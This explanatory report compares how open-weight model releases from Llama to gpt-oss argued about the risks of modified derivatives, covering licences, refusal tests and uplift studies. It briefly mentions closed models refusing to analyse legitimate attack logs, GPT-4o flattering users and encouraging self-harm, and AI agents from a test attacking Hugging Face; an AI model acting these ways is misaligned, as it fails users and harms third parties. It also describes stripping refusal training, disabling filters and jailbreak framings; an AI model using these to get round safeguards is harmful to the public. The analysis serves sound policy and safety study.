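# How major open-weight releases argued about modified-model risk, from Llama to gpt-oss

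## What changes when model weights are released, and what a release argument has to show

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. The developer sets them through training, which means running a very large number of examples through the model and adjusting the numbers until the outputs come close to the intended ones. Meta, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published the weights of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. A release argument is the set of reasons and evidence a developer gives, at release, that publishing the weights is acceptably safe. This is hardest to argue for modified models, or derivatives, which other people make from the published weights by further training, merging, compression or adding tools. The original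 developer usually never sees these derivatives and cannot take them back.

Model weights are ordinary files. The larger of the two models OpenAI released in August 2025 has 116.8 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 GiB, small enough to run on a single 80 GB graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years on one chip, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result without repeating that computation.

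"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that in software, open source means anyone can inspect, rebuild and redistribute the whole work, while many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. People can change a model's behaviour without that recipe, but they need it to check what the developer filtered out of the training data.

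### What a downloader can do

A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model through a website or an API (a programming interface). The provider can filter requests and answers, look for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and swap in a repaired model overnight.

The filters are the easiest of these controls to remove. They are usually separate programs wrapped around the model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes them as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. A developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, and a business concerned about its reputation may well use it, but anyone who doesn't want the filter can run the model without it.

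A downloader can also change the weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data or rewards. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and merging combines the weights of several models into one. In its 2024 report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed that such customisation typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and expected the gap to widen.

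Tools extend what a model can do without changing its weights. A language model alone only produces text, but someone who downloads it can connect it to a web browser, a code interpreter or any other program and let it work through a task over many steps. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web and run Python code, and developers can add their own functions.

The downloader can then republish the modified model. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held more than 3 million public models by December 2026, and that developers had built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Most of this is everyday engineering, but Casper and colleagues also report thousands of open-weight text models that people fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Once someone with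 the skill to do that publishes an altered copy, others only have to download it. When people modify derivatives further, it also becomes hard to establish who introduced a harmful behaviour and at which step.

Users can also bypass the safeguards on hosted models with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), and some providers let customers fine-tune models through the API. But the provider of a hosted model can still take countermeasures, for example by screening customers' training data or mixing safety examples into it. NTIA found that these measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

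A developer also cannot undo a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI cannot roll back in this way. Removing the files from Hugging Face would slow new users down but leave existing copies untouched. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7b, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party to send a takedown request to.

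In 2024 NTIA saw one partial exception for very large models, because they tend to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests can be sent. That exception has since shrunk. Muse Spark Open, the 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released in October 2026, can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

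### Three kinds of modification

Before releasing a model, most developers give it refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, such as questions about how to culture a dangerous pathogen.

Removing refusals reverses this training. As part of a test, OpenAI did this to its own model with an extra stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts, and it reported that the approach can be highly effective. The procedure changes which requests the model answers and is meant to leave its knowledge unchanged. If the weights contain no dangerous knowledge, a copy that no longer refuses may produce offensive answers but be of little use to someone making a weapon.

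A different kind of modification is meant to add a dangerous capability that the original model lacked. In the same project, OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss-120b on biology data from human experts and a cyber version on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking exercises. In actual misuse, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, as Casper and colleagues note.

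The remaining kind involves no bad intent. A company might fine-tune a model on its own customer-service transcripts and not notice that the model now refuses less often. Research that Özcan and colleagues cite found that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards this way with small, seemingly harmless changes, and that standard evaluations often miss the loss. The likely victims are the company's own customers, and the damage can spread through thousands of legitimate products.

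A developer who wants to rule out all three needs different evidence for each. For removed refusals, someone has to test what the model knows once it answers everything. For added capability, someone has to attempt the training and see how far it gets. For accidental weakening, someone has to run safety tests before and after a sample of ordinary fine-tuning jobs. A strong result on one of these is little evidence about the others. With enough fine-tuning on enough data, a downloader can undo any model's safeguards, so research on tamper resistance (how well a safeguard in the weights survives further training) can realistically aim only to increase the effort required.

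### How developers measure the danger

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, through training, tools or repeated attempts. It can raise a score a lot. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 5.2% with reasoning set to low and no tools, and 19.0% with the same weights, reasoning set to high and tools switched on. The score depends on the settings as well as the model, so a developer who reports only the weaker result understates what a downloader can get by choosing the stronger settings.

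Developers can't responsibly test a model by having it help build a weapon, so they use proxy evaluations, which are harmless tests that stand in for a dangerous ability. For one of these, OpenAI took 108 questions about common published laboratory protocols, put a serious error into each protocol, described the failed result and asked for the fix. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and over a year of laboratory experience answered the same questions. Their median score was 42%, and every model in the comparison scored lower. On a separate set of 350 virology questions, though, every model beat the human average of 40%. Both tests stand in for practical laboratory skill, but neither involves hands-on work, and a reader would get quite a different impression of the models depending on which result they saw.

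Uplift is the improvement in what a person can achieve with a model compared with what they can achieve without it, which is closer to what people worry about than the model's exam score. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed at a laboratory task with a search engine, while 16 of another 100 succeed with the search engine and a model. The uplift is six percentage points. In July 2024 NTIA judged that no model, open or closed, gave any uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons over what was already on the internet. That judgement covered the models of the time. By 2025 developers of closed models were reporting that their systems were approaching critical risk thresholds, and open models follow closed ones after a delay. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that delay at about 4.4 months, using data on the length of task a model can complete.

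The last distinction is between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is how dangerous a model's capabilities are in themselves, measured against a fixed threshold. Marginal risk is how much danger a release adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 60 points on a test of hazardous biology. If the best existing open model scores 55 and the new one scores 57, the new model is under the threshold and adds two points. If existing models already score 70 and the new one scores 71, the new model adds only one point but is well over the threshold. The second release is easier to defend than the first on marginal risk, but a developer who argues from absolute risk can't defend it.

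For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked the absolute question of whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability, the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. It also asked the marginal question of whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

The word "marginal" also leaves the baseline unspecified. Under NTIA's definition, a marginal risk must exceed the risks from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation. OpenAI's marginal-risk question covers only the last of these. NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Developers and their critics still dispute how much a marginal-risk argument can justify.

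### Four questions for every release

There is no common standard for what a developer must show before publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. OpenAI has said that its own testing should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. This is a demanding criterion, and any developer who tries to meet it has to forecast what modified versions could do. NTIA noted that most research examines models already released, so evidence for withholding a model might appear only after it is too late to do so.

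Four questions make the forecasts comparable across developers.

1. Which version did the developer test? It may have tested the model as released, a copy without refusals, or a copy retrained for harm. Under known jailbreaks, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe answer to 97.9% of prompts about non-violent crime. That figure describes the model OpenAI uploaded. It does not carry over to a copy that someone has trained to comply.

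2. What attacker did the developer assume? The possibilities run from a hobbyist who downloads somebody else's altered copy to a well-funded laboratory. OpenAI assumed a technically skilled adversary with strong training infrastructure, data from the harmful field and a large computing budget. Almost any model looks safe if the assumed attacker is weak enough. The assumption also has to hold for years, because fine-tuning methods not yet invented will work on weights that are already out.

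3. What did the developer compare the model with? The yardstick may be a fixed threshold, human experts, closed models or other open models, and it can move during the work. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with one DeepSeek model. Partway through, two more Chinese models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added both to the comparison.

4. What could anyone do after release? For a hosted model the answer includes patches, bans and withdrawal. For open weights it comes down to warnings, documentation and attempts to trace derivatives, so nearly everything that matters has to be in place on the day of publication. Casper and colleagues suggest staged deployment, in which a developer first gives partial access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

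### The releases

The releases compared here range from Meta's first LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters, to Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion, with 42 billion active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 was a turning point between the two. According to Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie ?*, the Chinese company released it in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and it rivalled closed American models at a much lower running cost.

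Meta departed from its open Llama line when it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, as ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) recounts, and it returned to open weights that August with the smaller Muse Glimmer. Meta said it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others can modify open weights and deploy them independently, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark Open model* (2026).

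| Release | Developer | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 |
| Gemma | Google | February 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | August 2025 |
| Later Gemma and DeepSeek models | Google; DeepSeek | 2026 |
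| Muse Glimmer | Meta | August 2026 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 |

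## Licences, access rules and stated principles

The earliest safety arguments for open weights relied on restricting who could have the weights, forbidding certain uses in a licence, or claiming that openness makes AI safer in general. None of these arguments requires testing a model, so they can cover modified models only if people obey the restrictions or if the claim about openness also holds for those models.

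### LLaMA's access list

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 under a non-commercial research licence and decided case by case who would get the weights, partly to prevent misuse. Researchers applied through Meta's GitHub page. The weights then appeared on the message board 4chan and on BitTorrent, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, said that the full model was online within days and that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal.

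Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. On 6 June 2023 they wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model (US Senate, 2023). As Next TV's *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern* notes, they accepted that open-source software can help research, but they thought wide distribution, authorised or not, had been a realistic prospect from the start. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes their warning that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

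Zuckerberg declined to comment to the technology news site VentureBeat beyond reaffirming Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI", which left the question about risk assessment unanswered. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, attacked the letter as "politics of intimidation" in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, and said officials find open source an easy target because it is harder to control. VentureBeat soon reported that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use, and Llama 2 followed in July.

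An access list for weights gives no protection against modification once a single recipient shares the file, because people who never applied can then fine-tune the model too. If a developer approves 1,000 people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

### What the licences require

With Llama 2, Meta relied on licence terms instead of selecting recipients. Licences since then fall roughly into two groups. Some companies wrote their own and attached a list of forbidden uses, while others adopted the MIT licence or Apache 2.0, both permissive software licences.

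| Release | Licence | Conditions on modified models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | Meta's community licence and acceptable use policy | Anyone may make them; distributors must pass on the licence |
| Gemma (2024) | Google's terms and prohibited use policy | Anyone may make them; distributors must pass on the use restrictions |
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | Anyone may make them; copies must keep the copyright and licence notice |
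| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | Anyone may make them; changed files must carry a notice |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | The Apache conditions above |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | The Apache conditions above |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Anyone may make them; larger companies need a separate agreement to sell access |

The Llama 2 licence lets users "create derivative works of, and make modifications to" the model. The acceptable use policy prohibits purposes such as weapons development, fraud and military work. It restricts what people do with a model, so someone could train away Llama 2's refusals without breaking the policy, as long as they did nothing forbidden with the result. To protect its business, Meta also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence, and barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve a competing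 language model.

Google went further with the first Gemma. Its terms define "Model Derivatives" broadly enough to include a separate model trained to imitate Gemma's outputs, and its prohibited use policy bans attempts to get round safety filters as well as harmful uses. Google also reserved the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise", though it's hard to see how it could remotely restrict a copy running on someone's own computer. It replaced all these terms with Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 in 2026.

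DeepSeek made a similar change much faster. It released the V3 weights under its own licence, which prohibited a list of uses, including military ones. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify the work "without restriction" as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. DeepSeek added that users could train other models on R1's outputs.

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a usage policy in which it, in substance, asks users to obey the law. The Apache licence requires "prominent notices" on changed files, which could help trace derivatives, but only if whoever makes the changes complies. Both the MIT and Apache licences disclaim warranties, which protects the developer from claims by users but does not protect third parties.

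Releases without a list of forbidden uses were already common in 2024. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) tabulates such models, many of them released under Apache 2.0 or MIT licences. Some developers gave advice instead. One model's documentation warned against using it with the public without further guardrails, which leaves the safety work to whoever modifies the model next.

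Meta used both a standard licence and a custom one in 2026. It released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, as The Indian Express reported, after an assessment under its own safety framework. For the much larger Muse Spark Open, it wrote the Muse Model License, which has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms". The main one, described in Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, applies to any business that, with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Such a business must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling API access to the model or to derivative outputs. Developers may fine-tune the model and use it to train smaller ones. The revenue threshold stops cloud companies from reselling Meta's work for free, but it has no bearing on how dangerous a modified copy is, since a small group with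 no revenue is well under it.

Normally, only the licensor or someone it authorises can enforce terms like these, and only against a person it can identify and bring before a court. A company that builds a product on Llama will probably comply, because it has a legal department and something to lose. A hosting site may take down a derivative when the developer complains. In practice, the developer can't enforce the terms against an anonymous user who downloads an altered copy. The legal basis is also uncertain, because lawyers dispute whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract, and someone who got the file from BitTorrent may never have agreed to one. MIT and plain Apache 2.0 have no harmful-use clause to enforce, so misuse is left to ordinary criminal law.

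The custom licences have some value because they show legitimate users what the developer considers unacceptable and give the developer grounds to cut off a business partner. They are therefore most useful against misuse by established companies, the group least likely to retrain a model for a weapons project.

### A Llama model in Chinese military research

In November 2024 Reuters reported on a case that the Llama licence clearly covered. Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool intended for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a very small amount for a language model, and described the work in a June 2024 paper.

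Meta's policy banned "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", along with espionage. Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke this policy. It also called the role of a single, outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI.

Meta's reply about authorisation shows how little the licence could do. Meta could declare a breach, end the licence and demand that the researchers delete their copies, but a military institute in another country has little reason to comply. The case came to light because the researchers published their work, and if they had kept it secret, Meta would have had nothing to respond to.

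Meta's point that the model was outdated is a better argument, and it doesn't depend on the licence. It is a marginal-risk argument that China's military would be about as capable without Llama, so the release added little. That may well have been true of a small early model. Establishing it would require comparing ChatBIT with what the same researchers could have built from a Chinese model, and Meta's answer included no such comparison. The argument also weakens as released models improve relative to the alternatives.

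Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, according to Business Standard's *Meta gives US military access to its AI*. The exception reportedly extended to similar agencies in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta called these uses "responsible and ethical". It was free to waive its own rule, but the rule then depended on who the military user was, which Meta could least control for weights already on the internet.

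By October 2026 Meta no longer treated Chinese use of its models as a problem in itself. Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI unit, expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and considered foreign adoption a good outcome, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

### Zuckerberg's 2024 essay

Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" in July 2024, alongside Llama 3.1. Much of it is a business case, with modification as one of the main attractions because organisations want to fine-tune models on their own data and keep control of the result. On safety, he distinguished unintentional harm, where a system misbehaves without anyone intending it, from intentional harm by a bad actor.

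On unintentional harm, he argued that more people can examine an open model and so should find more of its faults, as he said had happened with open-source software. This argument applies only partly to modified models. Outside researchers have found that ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, but someone then has to fix each derivative, and a company running its own altered copy may not hear of the problem or may not want to retrain it.

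Zuckerberg relied on a balance of power to address intentional harm. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him as writing that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". He accepts that bad actors will have the model, presumably without its refusals, and expects defenders to outmatch them. Unlike the licence argument, this one can hold even after safeguards are removed, but only if computing power decides the outcome. That is plausible for spam or for finding software flaws, where defenders can run the same model on more machines, but much less plausible for a pathogen, where they need vaccines, hospitals and time.

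Mark Zuckerberg wanted people to judge a model's danger against what a search engine already provides. He had defended this view at a closed Senate forum in September 2023. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, said there that his team had removed the safety controls from Llama 2 for about $800 and obtained instructions for a biological weapon, according to people who attended. Zuckerberg replied that such guides were already online. Harris disagreed, and added that the model gave its own level of detail and guidance in any case.

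They disagreed about the uplift from a modified model, which a trial with novices could measure. Neither an anecdote about one answer nor the fact that the internet contains dangerous information can settle that disagreement.

### The 2026 essay

A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg was more guarded. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In early 2026 Meta declined to release the weights of Muse Spark, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026).

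Mark Zuckerberg's essay of 10 August 2026, "The Future is for Everyone", again argued for wide release, with more emphasis on the balance of power. Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* quotes his view that treating "an extreme concentration of power" as the only safe path "seems inherently problematic". He argued that because people have conflicting values, no single system can be aligned with everyone, so safety has to come from many people holding comparable power.

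He supported this with thought experiments, which the marketing news site PPC Land describes. One person with a superintelligent system for breaking into computers could break into everything, but if everyone had one, everyone would harden their systems. PPC Land objects that he skips the cases in between, where access is broad but unequal. Those cases matter for modified models, since a hospital with old software and no security staff would still be vulnerable even if it could download the same model as its attacker.

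Zuckerberg argued that open-source systems have proven more secure because many people can find flaws and users can "easily upgrade to the latest most secure versions". Upgrading works for software because the user who installs the fix is the person it protects. A safer version of a model prevents misuse only if the attacker installs it, and the attacker has every reason to keep the old one.

He had a better example in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents from an OpenAI test. When the company tried to analyse the attack, closed commercial models treated its logs as potentially malicious, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*. The company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Open weights helped a defender in this case, but one incident can't show whether they help defenders more often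 than attackers.

Zuckerberg conceded more on biology and chemistry, where he called for "additional humility". He noted that dangerous synthesis had been possible for decades without becoming a frequent problem, but wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". PPC Land points out that he attached no threshold or monitoring to this promise. Changing strategy at that point would also not let Meta recall a model that someone had already used to cause harm.

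Casey Newton made a related criticism in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He found no explanation of how Zuckerberg's approach would deal with a harm that people cannot correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked in July for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Such tests would replace the general principle with evidence about each model. Zuckerberg argued that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

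The essay also had defenders with no stake in Meta's success. The digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026), which says it has worked to destroy Meta's surveillance business, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is vital to preventing a future in which "oligarchs control everything". Its concern about who controls AI doesn't imply anything about what a retrained model could do.

The one procedural change Zuckerberg offered was to have Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This could matter for modified models if the criteria required tests of altered copies, but he didn't commit to that. He also acknowledged that Meta remains a founder-controlled company.

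The hardest step to justify from Zuckerberg's premises is the one from wide access to open weights. A company can give billions of people a powerful model through a hosted service and keep its controls against misuse. Zuckerberg himself promised a private mode on Meta's service in which even Meta could not see what users do. Downloadable weights make users independent of the provider, which is a real benefit if they fear the provider, and let them retrain the model for any purpose. Meta weighs these effects differently for different models. In October 2026 it published Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, and Wang cited security as one reason Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology.

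## Meta's tests of Llama as released

From Llama 2 onwards, Meta published safety tests alongside its weights. Most measured how often the released model complied with requests it should have refused. A few measured whether the model made people or programs better at attacks. These attack tests are more useful for judging modified models, which may no longer refuse anything.

### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 as base models, which had only learned to continue text, and as Llama 2-Chat, which it had trained further to hold conversations and decline harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that accompanied the weights, describes how Meta taught the model to refuse. Annotators wrote prompts likely to draw out unsafe answers, and safe answers for the model to imitate. After a few thousand of these, Meta had annotators compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the safest. It then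 trained a second model to predict their choices and used that model's scores as the reward for training Llama 2-Chat.

When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version wrote one with a story about a robbery, while the latest version refused. But a model that refuses to write a scam email may still be able to, and a refusal test doesn't measure that ability.

To measure refusals, Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts, roughly a third of them multi-turn conversations. Three annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and Meta counted it as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of ChatGPT and the open models in the comparison. Meta cautioned that the results depended on the choice of prompts, the guidelines and the individual raters.

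More than 350 people also took part in red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. They included employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud. Over several rounds, the number of prompts that got past the smallest model's refusals fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. The refusals had become much harder to get past, but only for someone using the original model.

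The red team also checked whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. In *Llama 2*, Meta called the findings "marginal" and wrote that it had mitigated them. It had also tuned the models, it wrote, to avoid such topics and to diminish any capability they might have offered. If the tuning only taught the models to refuse, a downloader can reverse it, and the findings from before the mitigation apply to the modified copy.

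Meta came closest to testing altered versions in an experiment on its own training data. It trained six variants with between 0% and 100% of its safety examples and scored their answers for safety and helpfulness. Safety improved sharply as the share rose, while average helpfulness stayed the same. Meta wanted to know how much safety data to use, so it did not measure how much harm the 0% variant could do. But the steady helpfulness score suggests that someone could remove the safety training without losing much of the model's general usefulness.

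Meta published Llama 2's base models as well as the chat versions, so people could get a model without refusal training without having to remove it themselves. On a standard test of toxic language, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Meta had left most toxic material in the training data, partly so that developers could use the models for jobs like detecting hate speech. It told developers to deploy Llama 2 only after "significant safety tuning" and referred them to its *Responsible Use Guide*. This was sensible advice for a company building a product, but it didn't include an estimate of what happens when a developer ignores it.

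### Llama 3 and Llama Guard

Meta's tests for Llama 3.1 in July 2024 were larger. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a violation rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered, and a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that it declined. The false refusal rate matters because a model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero. Meta wrote more than 4,000 test prompts for each language or capability. The prompts were internal, and Meta acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the numbers. It also did not name its competitors.

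"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reported results for the model with and without Llama Guard 3, a separate model fine-tuned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Llama Guard reads the user's prompt and the main model's answer and flags content in listed hazard categories. Filtering both prompts and answers cut violations in English by 86% and raised false refusals by 102%. If Llama alone gave 100 harmful answers and 100 needless refusals, adding the filter would leave about 14 harmful answers and 202 needless refusals. The filter was weaker in other languages, and cut violations in Italian by 48%. It made no measured difference for indiscriminate weapons. The model may have already refused nearly all of those prompts, or the filter may have missed the ones that got through.

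Llama Guard is a filter separate from the main model, which is useful when a developer accidentally weakens the main model's refusals, because the filter stays unchanged. It is less clear how well the filter would then work, because Meta measured it on answers from the original 405-billion-parameter model, and a modified model may produce different kinds of harmful answers.

Meta's red team concentrated on prompt-based attacks, which it considered closer to real use. It found that long conversations, fictional framings and mixtures of languages could lead to harmful answers, and Meta used these findings to improve training. Meta warned that "malicious developers or adversarial users" might still find new jailbreaks, and it encouraged developers to use its safety tools. The refusal and red-team results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cover the model with and without its filter, but not a copy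 that a malicious developer has retrained.

### Why refusal results don't settle the matter

All these figures describe the model as released, which an attacker can alter. According to Tristan Harris, removing the refusals from Llama 2 cost about $800. OpenAI later raised the same objection to refusal tests when it released gpt-oss. Refusal rates still help predict what ordinary users will see, since most of them have no reason to alter the model.

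One reply from Meta is that safety depends on the whole system a developer builds around the model. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta (2024) expected developers to run filters "as a matter of best practice", and judged the risks to applications with the filters on. For risks to everyone else, they recommended that cloud companies hosting Llama 3 use Llama Guard to detect and block requests for help with attacks. Both measures depend on the developer or cloud company wanting to prevent misuse.

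Meta's stronger reply is that the model's refusals hardly matter if it has little dangerous ability. This argument can apply to modified copies, but only if someone measures the ability itself.

Wan and colleagues measured Llama 3's ability at phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious file or giving away secrets. They used a "helpful-only" version of the model so that safety training would not distort the results. The model tried to win the trust of a simulated victim, played by another language model, in conversation. A judge model scored 250 of these conversations for each system, and four people rated a small sample without knowing which model wrote what. On the human raters' scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, the largest Llama 3 averaged 2.62 and the open model Mixtral 8x22B averaged 1.53.

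Meta concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater phishing risk than models the public could already use. This is a marginal-risk argument. Because the test used a helpful-only model, its result is much more relevant to altered copies than any refusal rate. But the victims were simulated and may have been easier or harder to fool than people, and nobody trained the model specifically to deceive.

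In another experiment, Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 models attack a Windows server with known vulnerabilities by writing and running their own commands. Over 85 runs, the models were good at finding services and open ports, but every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed. The researchers noted that a malicious user might do better by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to better tools, but they did not test these modifications, which mattered most for their conclusion.

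### Two studies of uplift

Meta also tested uplift by giving people tasks with and without Llama 3. The cybersecurity study involved 62 Meta employees, half of them specialists in attacking computer systems and half technical staff without that experience. Each person spent an hour on a practice hacking challenge with internet access, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Wan and colleagues divided each attack into phases, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges, and recorded how many phases people completed and how long they took.

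With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and saved about nine minutes per phase, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge. Meta reported no significant uplift over a search engine.

The novices' 22% gain wasn't statistically significant, but Llama may still have helped them substantially. If the researchers used the usual 5% test with a symmetrical margin of error, the range around 22% included zero and therefore extended to at least 44%. They couldn't rule out that Llama helped novices complete 44% more phases, or possibly more. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they could detect only large effects.

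Everyone also worked without the model first, so practice in the first hour may have improved results in the second, which would exaggerate Llama's contribution. But some sessions ran into participants' scheduled meetings, and some participants hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, which would make that contribution look smaller. Randomly giving half the participants the model first would have addressed much of this.

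The study's results describe risk "without guardrail mitigations", so Llama Guard was off. The refusal training was probably still in place, because the researchers named only Llama 3 405B for this study, while for phishing they specified the helpful-only version. If the model refused some requests, the study underestimated what the same people could have done with a modified copy.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the chemical and biological study, in which teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack, covering acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. Some teams had no formal training, while others had moderate scientific or operational experience. The control teams used only the internet. The remaining teams also had Llama 3, connected to web search, software for running calculations, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists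 scored each plan for qualities such as scientific accuracy and chance of success, and used a structured process to reduce disagreement.

Meta found no significant uplift, whether it pooled all the teams or separated them by model and type of weapon. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely. The study is one of Meta's better pieces of evidence about modified models, because adding tools is a form of modification and the tools Meta supplied were good. But Meta did not specify whether the models' refusals were active, which makes a large difference in a test that asks for help with weapons.

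Meta did a power analysis beforehand to check that it had enough teams, but published neither the number of teams nor the size of the difference between the groups, so outsiders can't work out how large an effect the study could have missed. Suppose there were 20 teams in each group and their scores typically varied by 10 points around the average. The study would then have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 9 points, and would often have missed smaller ones. With 80 teams in each group, it would have had the same chance of detecting an improvement of about 4.5 points.

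### A randomised trial in a laboratory

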